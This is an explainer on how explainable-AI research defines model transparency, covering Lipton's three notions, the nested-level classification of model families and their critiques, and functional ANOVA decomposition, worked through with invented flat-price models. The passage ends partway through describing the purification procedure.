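# Algorithmic Transparency of Machine-Learning Models: Complexity and Decomposability as Criteria

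## What does it mean to call a machine-learning model transparent?

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the branch of machine-learning research that studies how people can understand models, call a model transparent when a person can see how it works from the model itself, without a separate tool to explain it. The opposite is a black box, where people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Most models fall somewhere between the two. Researchers judge how transparent a model is by how complex it is, whether a person can understand its parts one at a time, and how far the model and its training can be analyzed mathematically.

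In public policy, "algorithmic transparency" has a different meaning, which is disclosure about automated decisions. Some computer scientists also call a model "transparent" if outsiders can inspect it. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) want lenders to give applicants the true reasons for a refusal without letting competitors reconstruct the model. In the usual XAI vocabulary, such a model would be transparent even though it is kept secret.

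### Two small models

Most machine learning in practical use works from examples, each of which pairs some inputs with a known output. A learning algorithm takes a large set of these examples and produces a model that predicts the output for new inputs. Each input that the model uses is a feature, or variable. A feature can be a raw measurement or something that a developer computes beforehand. PHG Foundation's *black box interpretable machine learning* (2024) gives the example of a body mass index computed from height and weight. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines the trained model as a fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x), where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that the algorithm sets during training.

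Here is an invented model for the price of a flat, in euros:

price = 50,000 + 3,000 × (size in square metres) − 10,000 × (number of rooms)

This is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It has two features and three parameters. For a flat of 100 square metres with four rooms, it predicts a price of 50,000 + 300,000 − 40,000 = 310,000 euros. The usual learning algorithm for such a model is least squares, which finds the three parameters that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices over all the examples.

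A decision tree for the same task could predict a price of 250,000 euros for flats of 80 square metres or less. For larger flats, it could predict 340,000 euros if they have more than four rooms and 380,000 euros otherwise. Its parameters are the two cut-off points and the three prices. Learning algorithms for trees are usually greedy. They try many ways of splitting the examples in two, keep the split that best separates cheap flats from expensive ones, and then repeat the process within each group.

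The two models differ in how they combine the features. In the linear model, one more room lowers the price by 10,000 euros, whatever the size of the flat. In the tree, a fifth room does not change the price of a 70-square-metre flat but lowers that of a 100-square-metre flat by 40,000 euros. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A linear model can also have interactions if the developer adds a term such as size × rooms.

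A neural network for the same flats would pass the features through layers of simple units joined by weights, perhaps many thousands of them. Nobody can read a pricing rule from that many weights, so researchers apply a second method after training. LIME, a well-known technique, fits a small linear model to the network's predictions for flats with features similar to those of one chosen flat. This post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but it describes the network only near that flat, and even there it may be inaccurate. The three-parameter formula above is the model itself, so it describes every prediction exactly.

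### Lipton's three notions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist who was then at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant by the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or there was no definition, and his reading of the literature pointed to the second. He separated transparency from post-hoc explanation and divided transparency by whether a person is supposed to understand the whole model, its parts, or the learning algorithm. The 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* keeps the same division.

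*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton argues that fully understanding a model, in the strictest sense, means being able to contemplate all of it at once, which is possible only if the model is simple. This fits the common view that sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero, are easier to interpret than dense ones.

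A model can be simple in its size or in the work that a single prediction takes. A tree in which every path has ten tests can have 1,024 end points, too many to take in, yet any single prediction needs only ten comparisons. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might come in two kinds, one for each. He admitted that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Others would accept only very small models. In *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of his online textbook, Christoph Molnar doubts that anyone can picture a linear model with five features, since it is a surface in a space that people cannot imagine. Whether a model is simple enough also depends on who is simulating it. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) specifies a biologist,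 who should be able to carry out the computation for one DNA sequence step by step.

Developers seldom test whether a person can understand a model. They usually count its features and interactions instead, which is how complexity became a criterion in its own right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes simplicity, meaning compact models with fewer features and interactions, as a widely used proxy for transparency.

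A model has *decomposability* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. In Lipton's example of a medical decision tree, one node might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, each weight might stand for the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. This lets a person understand a model piece by piece even when the whole is too big to hold in mind. The biologists in the DNA example could check a single split against known biology and then plan an experiment on the corresponding stretch of sequence.

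Decomposability also requires that the inputs be understandable, so a model built on anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple. Lipton warned against accepting this notion blindly, because a weight can look more meaningful than it is. He pointed out that the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

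The flat-price model has the same problem. Its weight on rooms is negative because size is already in the formula, and among flats of equal size, buyers in this invented market prefer fewer, larger rooms. Molnar uses a similar case to argue that a weight can only be interpreted together with the other features in the model. Suppose that each additional room comes, on average, with 20 more square metres. If the developer drops size from the model and trains it again, the weight on rooms becomes positive (−10,000 + 20 × 3,000 = +50,000 euros), even though the flats and their prices have not changed.

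Some authors define decomposability more mathematically. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls a model decomposable if its output can be written as a sum or other combination of contributions, each from one variable or an interaction between variables. It adds that these contributions can still be hard to interpret. A model can therefore have this form without meeting Lipton's criterion, which requires the pieces to mean something to a person.

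Lipton's last notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the learning algorithm rather than the trained model. His example is the error surface of a linear model. For the flats, each choice of the three parameters gives a total error on the training examples, which can be pictured as the height of a surface above those parameter values. With least squares, the surface is a bowl. It has a single lowest point as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others, and this holds for any set of flats, even one not yet collected. A mathematician can therefore prove in advance that training will reach a single solution.

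Lipton had in mind systems that retrain themselves automatically as new data come in, where a guarantee of this sort gives some confidence about what will happen next time. When he wrote, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, offered no such guarantee. Its methods worked, but researchers did not understand why and could not promise success on a new problem. Lipton also remarked that humans are not transparent in any of the three ways. Molnar, who uses the notion in the same way, notes, however, that a person can know how an algorithm learns and still know nothing about the specific model it produced.

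Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not "intrinsically interpretable", a point that readers of his paper have often overlooked. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The three notions of transparency can also conflict. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs features that experts have engineered by hand, and those features may mean little to anybody else. The network works on raw or nearly raw inputs, which people do understand. Choosing the linear model for its well-understood training can therefore mean giving up intelligible inputs. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to first fix a definition and then show that the model meets it.

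### From three notions to nested levels

Many later authors know the three notions in a revised form. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 400 contributions to the field and adopted Lipton's terms, but ordered them as levels, which Lipton had not done. In their scheme, a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

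Their description of decision trees shows how the levels work. A small tree with understandable features is simulatable. If it grows until nobody can evaluate all of it, it becomes decomposable, since a person can still read its parts. If it grows further and uses complex relations between features, it is only algorithmically transparent. A tree's level therefore depends mostly on its size and the readability of its features. It is decomposable rather than only algorithmically transparent if a person can understand every part without additional tools.

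The order cannot hold if algorithmic transparency keeps Lipton's meaning. A neural network with two inputs and one layer of two hidden units has only nine parameters, so a person can work through it with a pocket calculator. But swapping the two hidden units gives a different set of parameters with the same predictions, so the error surface usually has at least two lowest points and training has no unique solution. The network is therefore simulatable but not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense.

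Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define the lowest level, algorithmic transparency, differently, as the user's ability to understand the process the model follows to produce any given output from its input data. The main condition is that the model be "fully explorable by means of mathematical analysis", even if no one can read it directly. This definition makes the nesting plausible, since mathematicians can presumably analyse any model that a person can work through by hand.

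### Two senses of algorithmic transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues changed the definition but kept the linear model as the example. They consider a linear model transparent because its error surface "can be understood and reasoned about", which lets the user understand how the model will act in every situation. Deep networks do not meet the definition because their error surface may be opaque and training has to approximate a solution by heuristic methods.

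The error surface does not support that argument, because it relates parameters to training error and doesn't describe how a finished model turns inputs into outputs. A developer who knows that the surface for the flat-price model is a bowl knows that least squares will produce one set of three numbers. To learn what the model predicts for a flat of 100 square metres, the developer needs the numbers themselves, and the error surface no longer matters once the developer has them.

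The phrase "algorithmic transparency" has two meanings. In the *training sense*, which is Lipton's, it means that people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, for example that it converges to a unique solution. In the *analysis sense*, it means that people can fully explore the trained model by mathematical analysis.

For linear regression the difference hardly shows, because it passes on both counts. It shows clearly with support vector machines. These are classifiers that compare a new case x with stored training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, and compute a score

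f(x) = b + c₁k(x₁, x) + c₂k(x₂, x) + …

where k, the kernel, measures similarity and the sign of the score decides the class. They belong to the family of kernel methods, which Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, use as their example of algorithmic transparency. The solution, they point out, is the unique answer to a convex optimisation problem, one whose error surface has no false bottoms, and anyone can obtain it again from the same data. (Shortcuts such as stopping the training early can spoil this.) Neural networks do less well with them, because several local minima make the solution hard to reproduce. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in their table of model families, deny support vector machines all three levels of transparency, the lowest included. So the same kind of model passes in the training sense and fails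 in the analysis sense.

It is debatable whether support vector machines should fail the criterion of algorithmic transparency. Their score is an explicit formula that can be analysed mathematically, but Roscher and colleagues observe that the input-output relation of a neural network can also be written down in mathematical terms. If an explicit formula were enough, nearly every model would be algorithmically transparent in the analysis sense and the label would be worthless. "Fully explorable" has to mean something stronger, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues offer no test for it, so it is unsurprising that others judge differently. *Explainable AI* (2021) lists support vector machines among the transparent methods and credits them with all three properties.

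The opposite case is k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts the class of a new example by a vote among the k most similar stored examples. Training consists only of storing the data, so there is no error surface and nothing to converge, and the training sense barely applies. Yet Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, use this method to illustrate algorithmic transparency because the procedure from input to output is clear. They follow the analysis sense and require only that the user can inspect the model "through a mathematical analysis". Some of the older meaning remains in their explanation of why neural networks do not qualify, where they mention an "elusive loss function" and a training objective that can only be approximated.

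The analysis sense has since spread widely, often under Lipton's name. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method to one main dimension of transparency, citing Lipton for the scheme. They describe algorithmic transparency as a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. Under it they place k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They place linear regression, Lipton's own example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) applies the same sense to trees with a linear formula at each end point, and concludes that they are always algorithmically transparent, however large, because mathematical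 tools can analyse them. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) repeats the nested levels and the wording about inputs and outputs.

Like Roscher and colleagues and Molnar, *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses transparency in the training sense, tying the term to the specific learning algorithm behind a system. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) recommends separating the learning phase from the trained model whenever someone asks for an explanation, because the two raise different questions. A person may want to know which objective the algorithm optimized and where the data came from in the learning phase, or why the trained model made a particular prediction.

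Other authors combine the two meanings. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) defines algorithmically transparent models as those "whose training can get investigated mathematically", which takes the focus on training from Lipton and the test of mathematical analysis from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Lipton's advice about the word "interpretable" applies here too, because a reader who learns only that a model is algorithmically transparent cannot tell whether someone has proved a fact about its training or merely found its formula manageable.

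## How does the explainable-AI literature sort model families by transparency?

Researchers usually apply the three levels to whole families of models, such as decision trees or neural networks. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classified eleven families in a table that later surveys have reprinted and adapted. They treat six families as transparent, and a model from one of these can be at any of the three levels, depending on its size and features. The other five meet none of the three levels, so people need post-hoc explanations to understand them.

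The six model families include linear regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. Logistic regression, which is grouped with linear regression, turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Rule learners produce lists of if-then rules. Generalized additive models (GAMs) add up one curve per feature and sometimes include a few interactions between features. Bayesian models are networks of variables whose links represent statistical dependence, for example between diseases and symptoms.

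This is a condensed version of the criteria for the six families:

| Family | Simulatable | Decomposable at most | Open only to mathematical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | Readable features, very few interactions | Features still readable, but too many features and interactions to take in at once | Features and interactions too complex to read |
| Decision trees | Small tree, few features with plain meanings | Too big to evaluate as a whole, but rules still readable | Bigger still, with complex relations between features |
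| k-nearest neighbours | Few, understandable features and a simple similarity measure | Too complex to simulate, but a person can study the features and the measure separately | Measure impossible to break down, or far too many features |
| Rule learners | Readable features, manageable number of rules | Too many rules to study except in small groups | Rules too complicated and too numerous |
| GAMs | Features, curves and interactions within human grasp | Interactions too complex to simulate | Features and interactions too complex to read |
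| Bayesian models | Variables and their relationships clear to the audience | Too many variables to study except a few at a time | Relationships unclear even in small pieces, and complex variables |

The row for decision trees follows the survey's text rather than its table. The table's cells for trees describe merits that a small tree has all at once, such as rules that leave the data unchanged, so they don't distinguish one level of transparency from the next.

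A model drops a level when it has too many parts or when the parts themselves are hard to understand. A rule learner can drop because it has too many rules or because its rules are too long. A k-nearest neighbours model can drop because k is so high that a person cannot follow the vote. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not mention the number of stored examples, which matters at least as much. With 10,000 stored flats, a person would have to compute 10,000 similarities to find the nearest three. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), which has its own comparison table, is stricter about k-nearest neighbours. It accepts that these models can be easy to simulate with up to three features, when people can still draw the space of examples, but concludes that they often cannot be simulated in practice.

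The five families that fail are tree ensembles (which combine the predictions of many trees), support vector machines, and multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent neural networks. A single tree can reach the top level, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that a combination of trees loses every transparent property.

### A logistic regression that grows

Suppose that an estate agency wants to know how likely a flat is to sell within a month. Here is an invented logistic regression with five features:

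score = 1.5 − 0.1 × (percentage by which the asking price exceeds the local average) − 0.02 × (age of the building in years) − 0.2 × (kilometres to the nearest station) + 0.5 × (lift) + 0.3 × (balcony)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The last two features are 1 if the flat has a lift and a balcony, respectively, and 0 if not. A flat with both, in a 25-year-old building 1.5 kilometres from a station and priced 10 percent above the average, scores 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 62 percent. Anyone with a calculator can repeat this in a minute. The model is simulatable because its features are readable and it has no interactions.

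Now suppose the agency expands the model to 60 readable features and 40 products of two features, such as age × lift. With the constant, it has 101 parameters, and one prediction can take 140 multiplications and 100 additions. Few people could keep such a formula in mind, but they can still read it in pieces. If the weight on lift is 0.5 and the weight on age × lift is 0.01, a lift adds 0.6 to the score in a 10-year-old building and 1.0 in a 50-year-old one. The weight on lift alone would be misleading, so a reader has to read each feature together with its products. The model is no longer simulatable in any ordinary sense, but it is decomposable. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe this kind of reading as component analysis and point out that it doesn't require understanding the whole model.

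Finally, suppose that the agency buys data from a supplier that has anonymized the inputs as V1 to V200, and builds a model with 3,000 terms, one of which is V17 × V112. The model has too many terms to be simulatable, and it isn't decomposable because nobody at the agency knows what a term like V17 × V112 stands for. It is still algorithmically transparent in the analysis sense, because an analyst can rank the terms by size or calculate whether a given change in V17 would reverse a decision. In the training sense, little has changed since the five-feature version, because the error surface of a logistic regression has no local minima that aren't also global minima, however many terms the model has.

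All three models belong to the same family and come from the same learning algorithm. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues allow for differences in transparency within a family, writing that a linear or logistic regression has to stay small and use understandable variables to remain simulatable and decomposable.

### Thresholds and audiences

They give no numbers for how small a model must be, only phrases such as "kept to a minimum" and "within human capabilities". It is therefore unclear whether the 101-parameter model qualifies. A patient person could work through its 240 operations in an hour or so, but Lipton left open whether an hour is a reasonable time.

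Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels of splits, and so to at most 64 end points, to keep them simulatable. For symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit the data, they capped the size of the formula at a value between 15 and 70. They allowed their explainable boosting machines, a modern type of GAM, at most two interactions.

Billa and colleagues were less strict with linear models, which they count as decomposable. One of their methods is a regression on powers and products of the features up to the third degree, which gives 39,710 possible terms for 60 features. Training sets many of the weights to zero, but there is no guarantee that few enough terms will remain for a person to read. They acknowledge that the model becomes less transparent as the number of terms grows.

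The borders also depend on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, and they concede that a linear or logistic regression may need post-hoc visualization for non-experts. Their table nevertheless lists post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for this family. They also cite a study of how to present logistic regression, in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46 percent when they saw natural frequencies, such as "6 out of 10 flats". A classification by model family does not account for this effect of presentation.

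### Families and individual models

A more basic problem is that simulatability and decomposability belong to individual models rather than to families. Lipton had already said that no family is intrinsically interpretable, and others have repeated the point for their own fields. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) observes that people who call regression models or decision trees interpretable tacitly assume only a few features. A model from an "interpretable" class can still be what many would call a black box. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl make a similar point about linear models with hundreds of features and about deep trees.

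*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) objects to treating even simple linear models as interpretable without conditions. It argues that this confuses interpretability with ease of computation, and that people wrongly read the weights as the effects of the features. It extends the objection to GAMs because their supporters also equate interpretability with simplicity.

Besides passing some models too easily, the classification fails others too easily. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues themselves count a neural network as simulatable if it consists of a single perceptron, a unit that computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. Belle and Papantonis also rate tree ensembles as failing every level of transparency in their version of the table, but they add in a footnote to their discussion of decision trees that an ensemble of a few trees could still be transparent.

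In fact, even an ensemble of hundreds of trees can be transparent. Boosting is a way of training an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Suppose that a developer boosts trees with only one split each, again to predict flat prices, and gets a starting value of 200,000 euros and three trees:

- add 50,000 if the flat is larger than 60 square metres;
- add 80,000 if it is larger than 90 square metres;
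- subtract 30,000 if it has more than four rooms.

The first two trees use only size, so the developer can merge them into one curve. This curve adds nothing up to 60 square metres, 50,000 euros between 60 and 90, and 130,000 euros above 90. The third tree gives a curve for the number of rooms. The prediction is the starting value plus the two curves, so the ensemble is a GAM. In the same way, 500 one-split trees on five features can be merged into five step-shaped curves, with at most 505 steps in total, without changing any prediction.

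Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, give the general rule that an ensemble whose trees have at most d levels of splits cannot contain an interaction of more than d features, because each path through a tree tests at most d different features. An ensemble with one level is a generalized additive model (GAM), and a second level adds interactions between pairs of features, which people can plot as heat maps. A two-level ensemble with five features can therefore be shown in at most five curves and ten heat maps.

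This ensemble gets three crosses when classified by family, but the same function classified as a GAM can be decomposable, or even simulatable if its curves are simple enough. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) even recommend boosted one-split trees as a powerful way to train GAMs. Billa and colleagues classify explainable boosting machines as decomposable, yet according to Yang and colleagues these have the same form as ensembles of two-level trees. The two differ mainly in the order in which training fits the pieces.

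The ensemble is readable only after someone merges the trees, but for one-split trees this is just addition, which changes the layout of the formula and none of its predictions. The need to merge them is therefore a weak defense of the table, even though a decomposable model must be understandable without additional tools and Yang and colleagues describe their conversion algorithm as partly a post-hoc tool. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also allow "decomposition techniques" for GAMs with complicated interactions, so they can hardly forbid a simpler operation here.

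The crosses are more convincing for ensembles of deep trees. A hundred five-level trees can have 3,200 end points, compared with 400 for a hundred two-level trees, and each five-level tree can contain interactions of five features. Yang and colleagues stop at three levels because interactions of four or more features become hard to process and even harder to read.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to explain an ensemble's decisions, and also finds that this depends on how the ensemble is built. A computer can efficiently find several types of explanation for an ensemble with a small number of trees, but explaining even two linear models that vote together is intractable. The paper judges interpretability by computing time rather than human understanding, but its results also don't support a single rating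 for all ensembles.

### Are the levels nested?

In this scheme, a simulatable model must also be decomposable, but this depends heavily on how the two terms are defined. Suppose the supplier of the five-feature logistic regression anonymizes the inputs and leaves the weights unchanged. A person can still compute each prediction in a minute, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but it is not decomposable because nobody knows what the inputs mean.

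Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by also requiring readable features for simulatability. The five-term model then drops to the lowest level, alongside the 3,000-term model. The levels stay nested, but the rating no longer distinguishes the short formula from the long one.

It is also unclear whether a model can lose its decomposability through size alone. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* classifies trees with a linear formula at each end point as decomposable "even if they grow big", as long as each split uses one feature and the features are understandable, and treats only simulatability as dependent on depth. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a rule set can become so large and complicated that only mathematical tools will help. The first view fits the definition better, since adding a readable rule to a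 list does not make the other rules less readable, although a person who can read any single rule in a very large set may still understand very little about the model.

Size and readability are better treated as two separate scales, because a model of any size can have readable or unreadable parts. A single ranking works only if models tend to become larger and less readable together, as the invented regression did in its last step.

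### A guide for choosing methods

The best defence of the table is that it is meant as a guide. Developers have to choose a model family before they have a trained model to inspect, so it helps them to know that trees are often readable and deep networks almost never are. Belle and Papantonis, who wrote partly for practitioners in industry, say that their comparisons give only "an intuitive picture of model capabilities". They call the usual division into transparent and opaque families a convention, which persists partly because hardly anyone uses a single perceptron in practice and tree ensembles typically contain many trees.

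This defence answers most of the criticism about tiny networks, but not the problem of one-split trees. The developer sets the maximum depth of the trees before training, so a guide could easily have separate rows for shallow and deep ensembles. The defence also doesn't help anyone judging a finished model. The model itself is then available, and Lipton advised showing directly that it meets the definition.

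Later papers have changed the scheme in different ways. In *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the original survey, a model's family sets only its minimum level of transparency. Models in the six transparent families are "always algorithmically transparent", and an individual model can reach a higher level if its variables are understandable and not too numerous. This is clearer than the original because it separates what holds for a whole family from what has to be checked in each model. The lowest level is still open to dispute, since it excludes boosted one-split trees unless someone classes them as a generalized additive model (GAM).

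Love, Fang and colleagues (2022) reprinted the table in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Precepts, Methods, and Opportunities for Research in Construction*, but replaced "tree ensembles" with "random forest", an ensemble whose trees are trained independently on different samples of the data. Their version no longer gives boosted trees a cross, and they do not discuss the change. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* contradicts both versions by listing random forests among the inherently interpretable models, with linear regression and decision trees.

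In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Timo Speith compared eleven papers, including those of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and Belle and Papantonis. He reports the same six families as commonly explainable, provided the models are not so large that they become black boxes and need post-hoc methods themselves. Speith prefers to call these families "ante-hoc explainable" (explainable from the start) rather than "transparent", because a deep network whose weights are all public is transparent in the everyday sense but still incomprehensible.

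Like Lipton, Speith distinguishes understanding a whole decision tree from tracing one of its decisions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) applies this distinction when comparing model families, rating complexity globally, for the entire model, and locally, for one prediction. A huge tree with short paths therefore gets a poor global rating and a good local one, whereas the hierarchy of transparency levels would give it a single rating.

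Billa and colleagues instead gave each method a single main label. This is convenient for organizing a benchmark, but a label can be wrong for a particular model. Their five-feature logistic regressions would count as decomposable and a 64-leaf tree as simulatable, although most people would find the regression easier to work through from beginning to end. Billa and colleagues compared the methods on accuracy and training time rather than using the labels to rank them by interpretability, because they knew of no objective measure of interpretability that works across families.

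## How can a model be split into the effects of single variables and their interactions?

One way to take a model apart is to read the parts it already has, such as the weights of a linear model or the nodes of a tree. This is what Lipton meant by decomposability. The other is to split the function the model computes into a sum of effects, one for each feature and each combination of features. Researchers call this a functional decomposition. It needs only the model's predictions, so it also works for a neural network.

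The two ways can produce different pieces. Someone who reads the nodes of the earlier decision tree for flat prices finds a question about size and then, for large flats, a question about rooms. Written as a sum, the same tree is

price = 250,000 + 130,000 × L − 40,000 × L × R

where L is 1 for flats larger than 80 square metres, R is 1 for flats with more than four rooms, and both are otherwise 0. The question about rooms has become an interaction with size.

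### Terms of every order

For a model with d features, the general formula is

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is usually the average prediction. The first sum contains the main effects, one function per feature, and the second contains an interaction for every pair of features. Terms for three features follow, then four, up to a single term that uses all features. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid, 2024) treats terms with three or more features as the less interpretable part of a model, since no simple plot exists for them.

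Every set of features gets its own term, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features give 1,023 possible terms, not counting the constant, including 10 main effects, 45 pairs and 120 triples. Twenty features give more than a million. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, argue that people can hope to understand a whole model this way only if it consists of low-dimensional terms. There is some evidence that many models nearly do. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, found that main effects and pairs often captured most of the variance in a model's output across the datasets and model types they tried.

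### One function, several decompositions

Here is an invented model with two yes-or-no features. It predicts how far above the asking price a flat will sell, in tens of thousands of euros:

f = 1 + 2a + b + 3ab

where a is 1 if the flat has a lift and b is 1 if it has a balcony. The prediction is 1 for a flat with neither, 3 with only a lift, 2 with only a balcony, and 7 with both.

The formula seems to come with its own decomposition: a main effect of 2a, a main effect of b and an interaction of 3ab. But these two formulas give exactly the same four predictions:

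f = 1 + 5a + 4b − 3 × (1 if the flat has a lift or a balcony or both)

f = 1 + 3.5a + 2.5b − 1.5 × (1 if the flat has exactly one of them)

In the original formula, the balcony's own effect is 1 and the interaction is positive, so a reader would conclude that lifts and balconies reinforce each other. In the next formula, the balcony's own effect is 4 and the interaction is negative, so a reader would conclude that they partly duplicate each other.

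Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use the logical operations AND, OR and exclusive OR to show that the same model can be split in more than one way. The three look like different interactions, but each can replace another if the main effects are adjusted. This ambiguity also arises in practice, because the training of boosted two-level trees doesn't favour main effects over interactions. An effect that one feature could account for alone may therefore be assigned to the interactions.

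To get a unique decomposition, researchers need a constraint that determines which part of the function belongs to which term. They usually aim for the simpler terms to account for as much of the function as possible, so that an interaction contains only what the main effects can't express.

### Functional ANOVA for independent features

The oldest solution goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It is now called functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance, and in its classical form it requires independent features, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the others. Suppose that half of all flats have a lift, half have a balcony, and the two are independent. The four kinds of flat are then equally common, and the calculation goes as follows:

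1. The constant is the average prediction, (1 + 3 + 2 + 7) / 4 = 3.25.
2. Flats with a lift average 5 and flats without one average 1.5, so the main effect of the lift is +1.75 or −1.75.
3. Flats with a balcony average 4.5 and flats without one average 2, so the main effect of the balcony is +1.25 or −1.25.
4. The interaction is the remainder. It is +0.75 for flats with both or neither, and −0.75 for flats with exactly one.

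For a flat with both, the terms add up to 3.25 + 1.75 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 7, as they should.

These steps follow the rule that each term must average to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. With independent features, this makes all the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. Here the lift contributes 3.0625, the balcony 1.5625 and the interaction 0.5625, for a total of 5.1875. The interaction accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance, even though the product 3ab has the largest coefficient of any feature term in the original formula. The main effects include most of what this product adds to the predictions, because most of it is, on average, a benefit of having a lift or of having a balcony.

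### Hooker's version for dependent features

Features in real data are rarely independent. Suppose lifts and balconies mostly occur in the same modern buildings, so that 45 percent of flats have both, 45 percent have neither, 5 percent have only a lift, and 5 percent have only a balcony. Half of all flats still have a lift, and half have a balcony.

Repeating the four steps above would now mix up the effects of the two features. For example, the even simpler model f = a ignores balconies, but its average prediction is 0.9 among flats with a balcony and 0.1 among flats without one, because balconies and lifts usually occur together. The balcony would get a main effect of ±0.4, and an interaction of the same size would have to cancel it. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models that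 predict how long patients survive, a decomposition based on such conditional averages can assign an effect to a feature with no direct influence on the prediction.

In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA, building on work by Charles Stone. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, the lift–balcony interaction must be uncorrelated with any function of the lift or the balcony alone.

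With two yes-or-no features, the interaction is easy to calculate. Let p be the interaction for flats with both features or neither, and q the interaction for flats with exactly one. The interaction must average zero among flats with a lift, so 0.45p + 0.05q = 0 and q = −9p. It must also account for the part of the predictions that no sum of main effects can produce. This part is 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3, the amount by which a balcony raises the value of a lift. Therefore 2p − 2q = 20p = 3, which gives p = 0.15 and q = −1.35.

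The variance of the interaction is 0.9 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 1.35² = 0.2025. The variance of the predictions is now 8.3275, so the interaction's share has fallen from 11 percent to about 2.4 percent, although the model is the same. The share fell partly because flats on which the interaction makes a large difference have become rare, and partly because the effects of lift and balcony now usually have the same sign, which makes the predictions vary more. The main effects are still ±1.75 and ±1.25, but their correlation adds 3.5 to the total variance, and there is no obvious way to divide this amount between the two features.

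Hooker's decomposition is unique only if the data are varied enough. Ferrere and colleagues assume that every combination of feature values has a probability density above some minimum. If lifts and balconies always came together, 1 + 6a and 1 + 6b would predict every flat equally well, and we could not use the data to choose between them. If the two features agree in 90 percent of flats, the decomposition is unique, but it depends on the 10 percent where they differ.

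### Purification

For a model made of steps, such as an ensemble of shallow trees, Lengerich and colleagues found a simple way to compute this decomposition. They start from the terms that training happened to produce and move the excess downwards. For a pair of features, the interaction is a table of numbers, and the procedure is:

1. Compute the average of each row, weighting each cell by how common it is. Subtract the average from the row and add it to the main effect of the feature that defines the row.
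2. Do the same for the columns.
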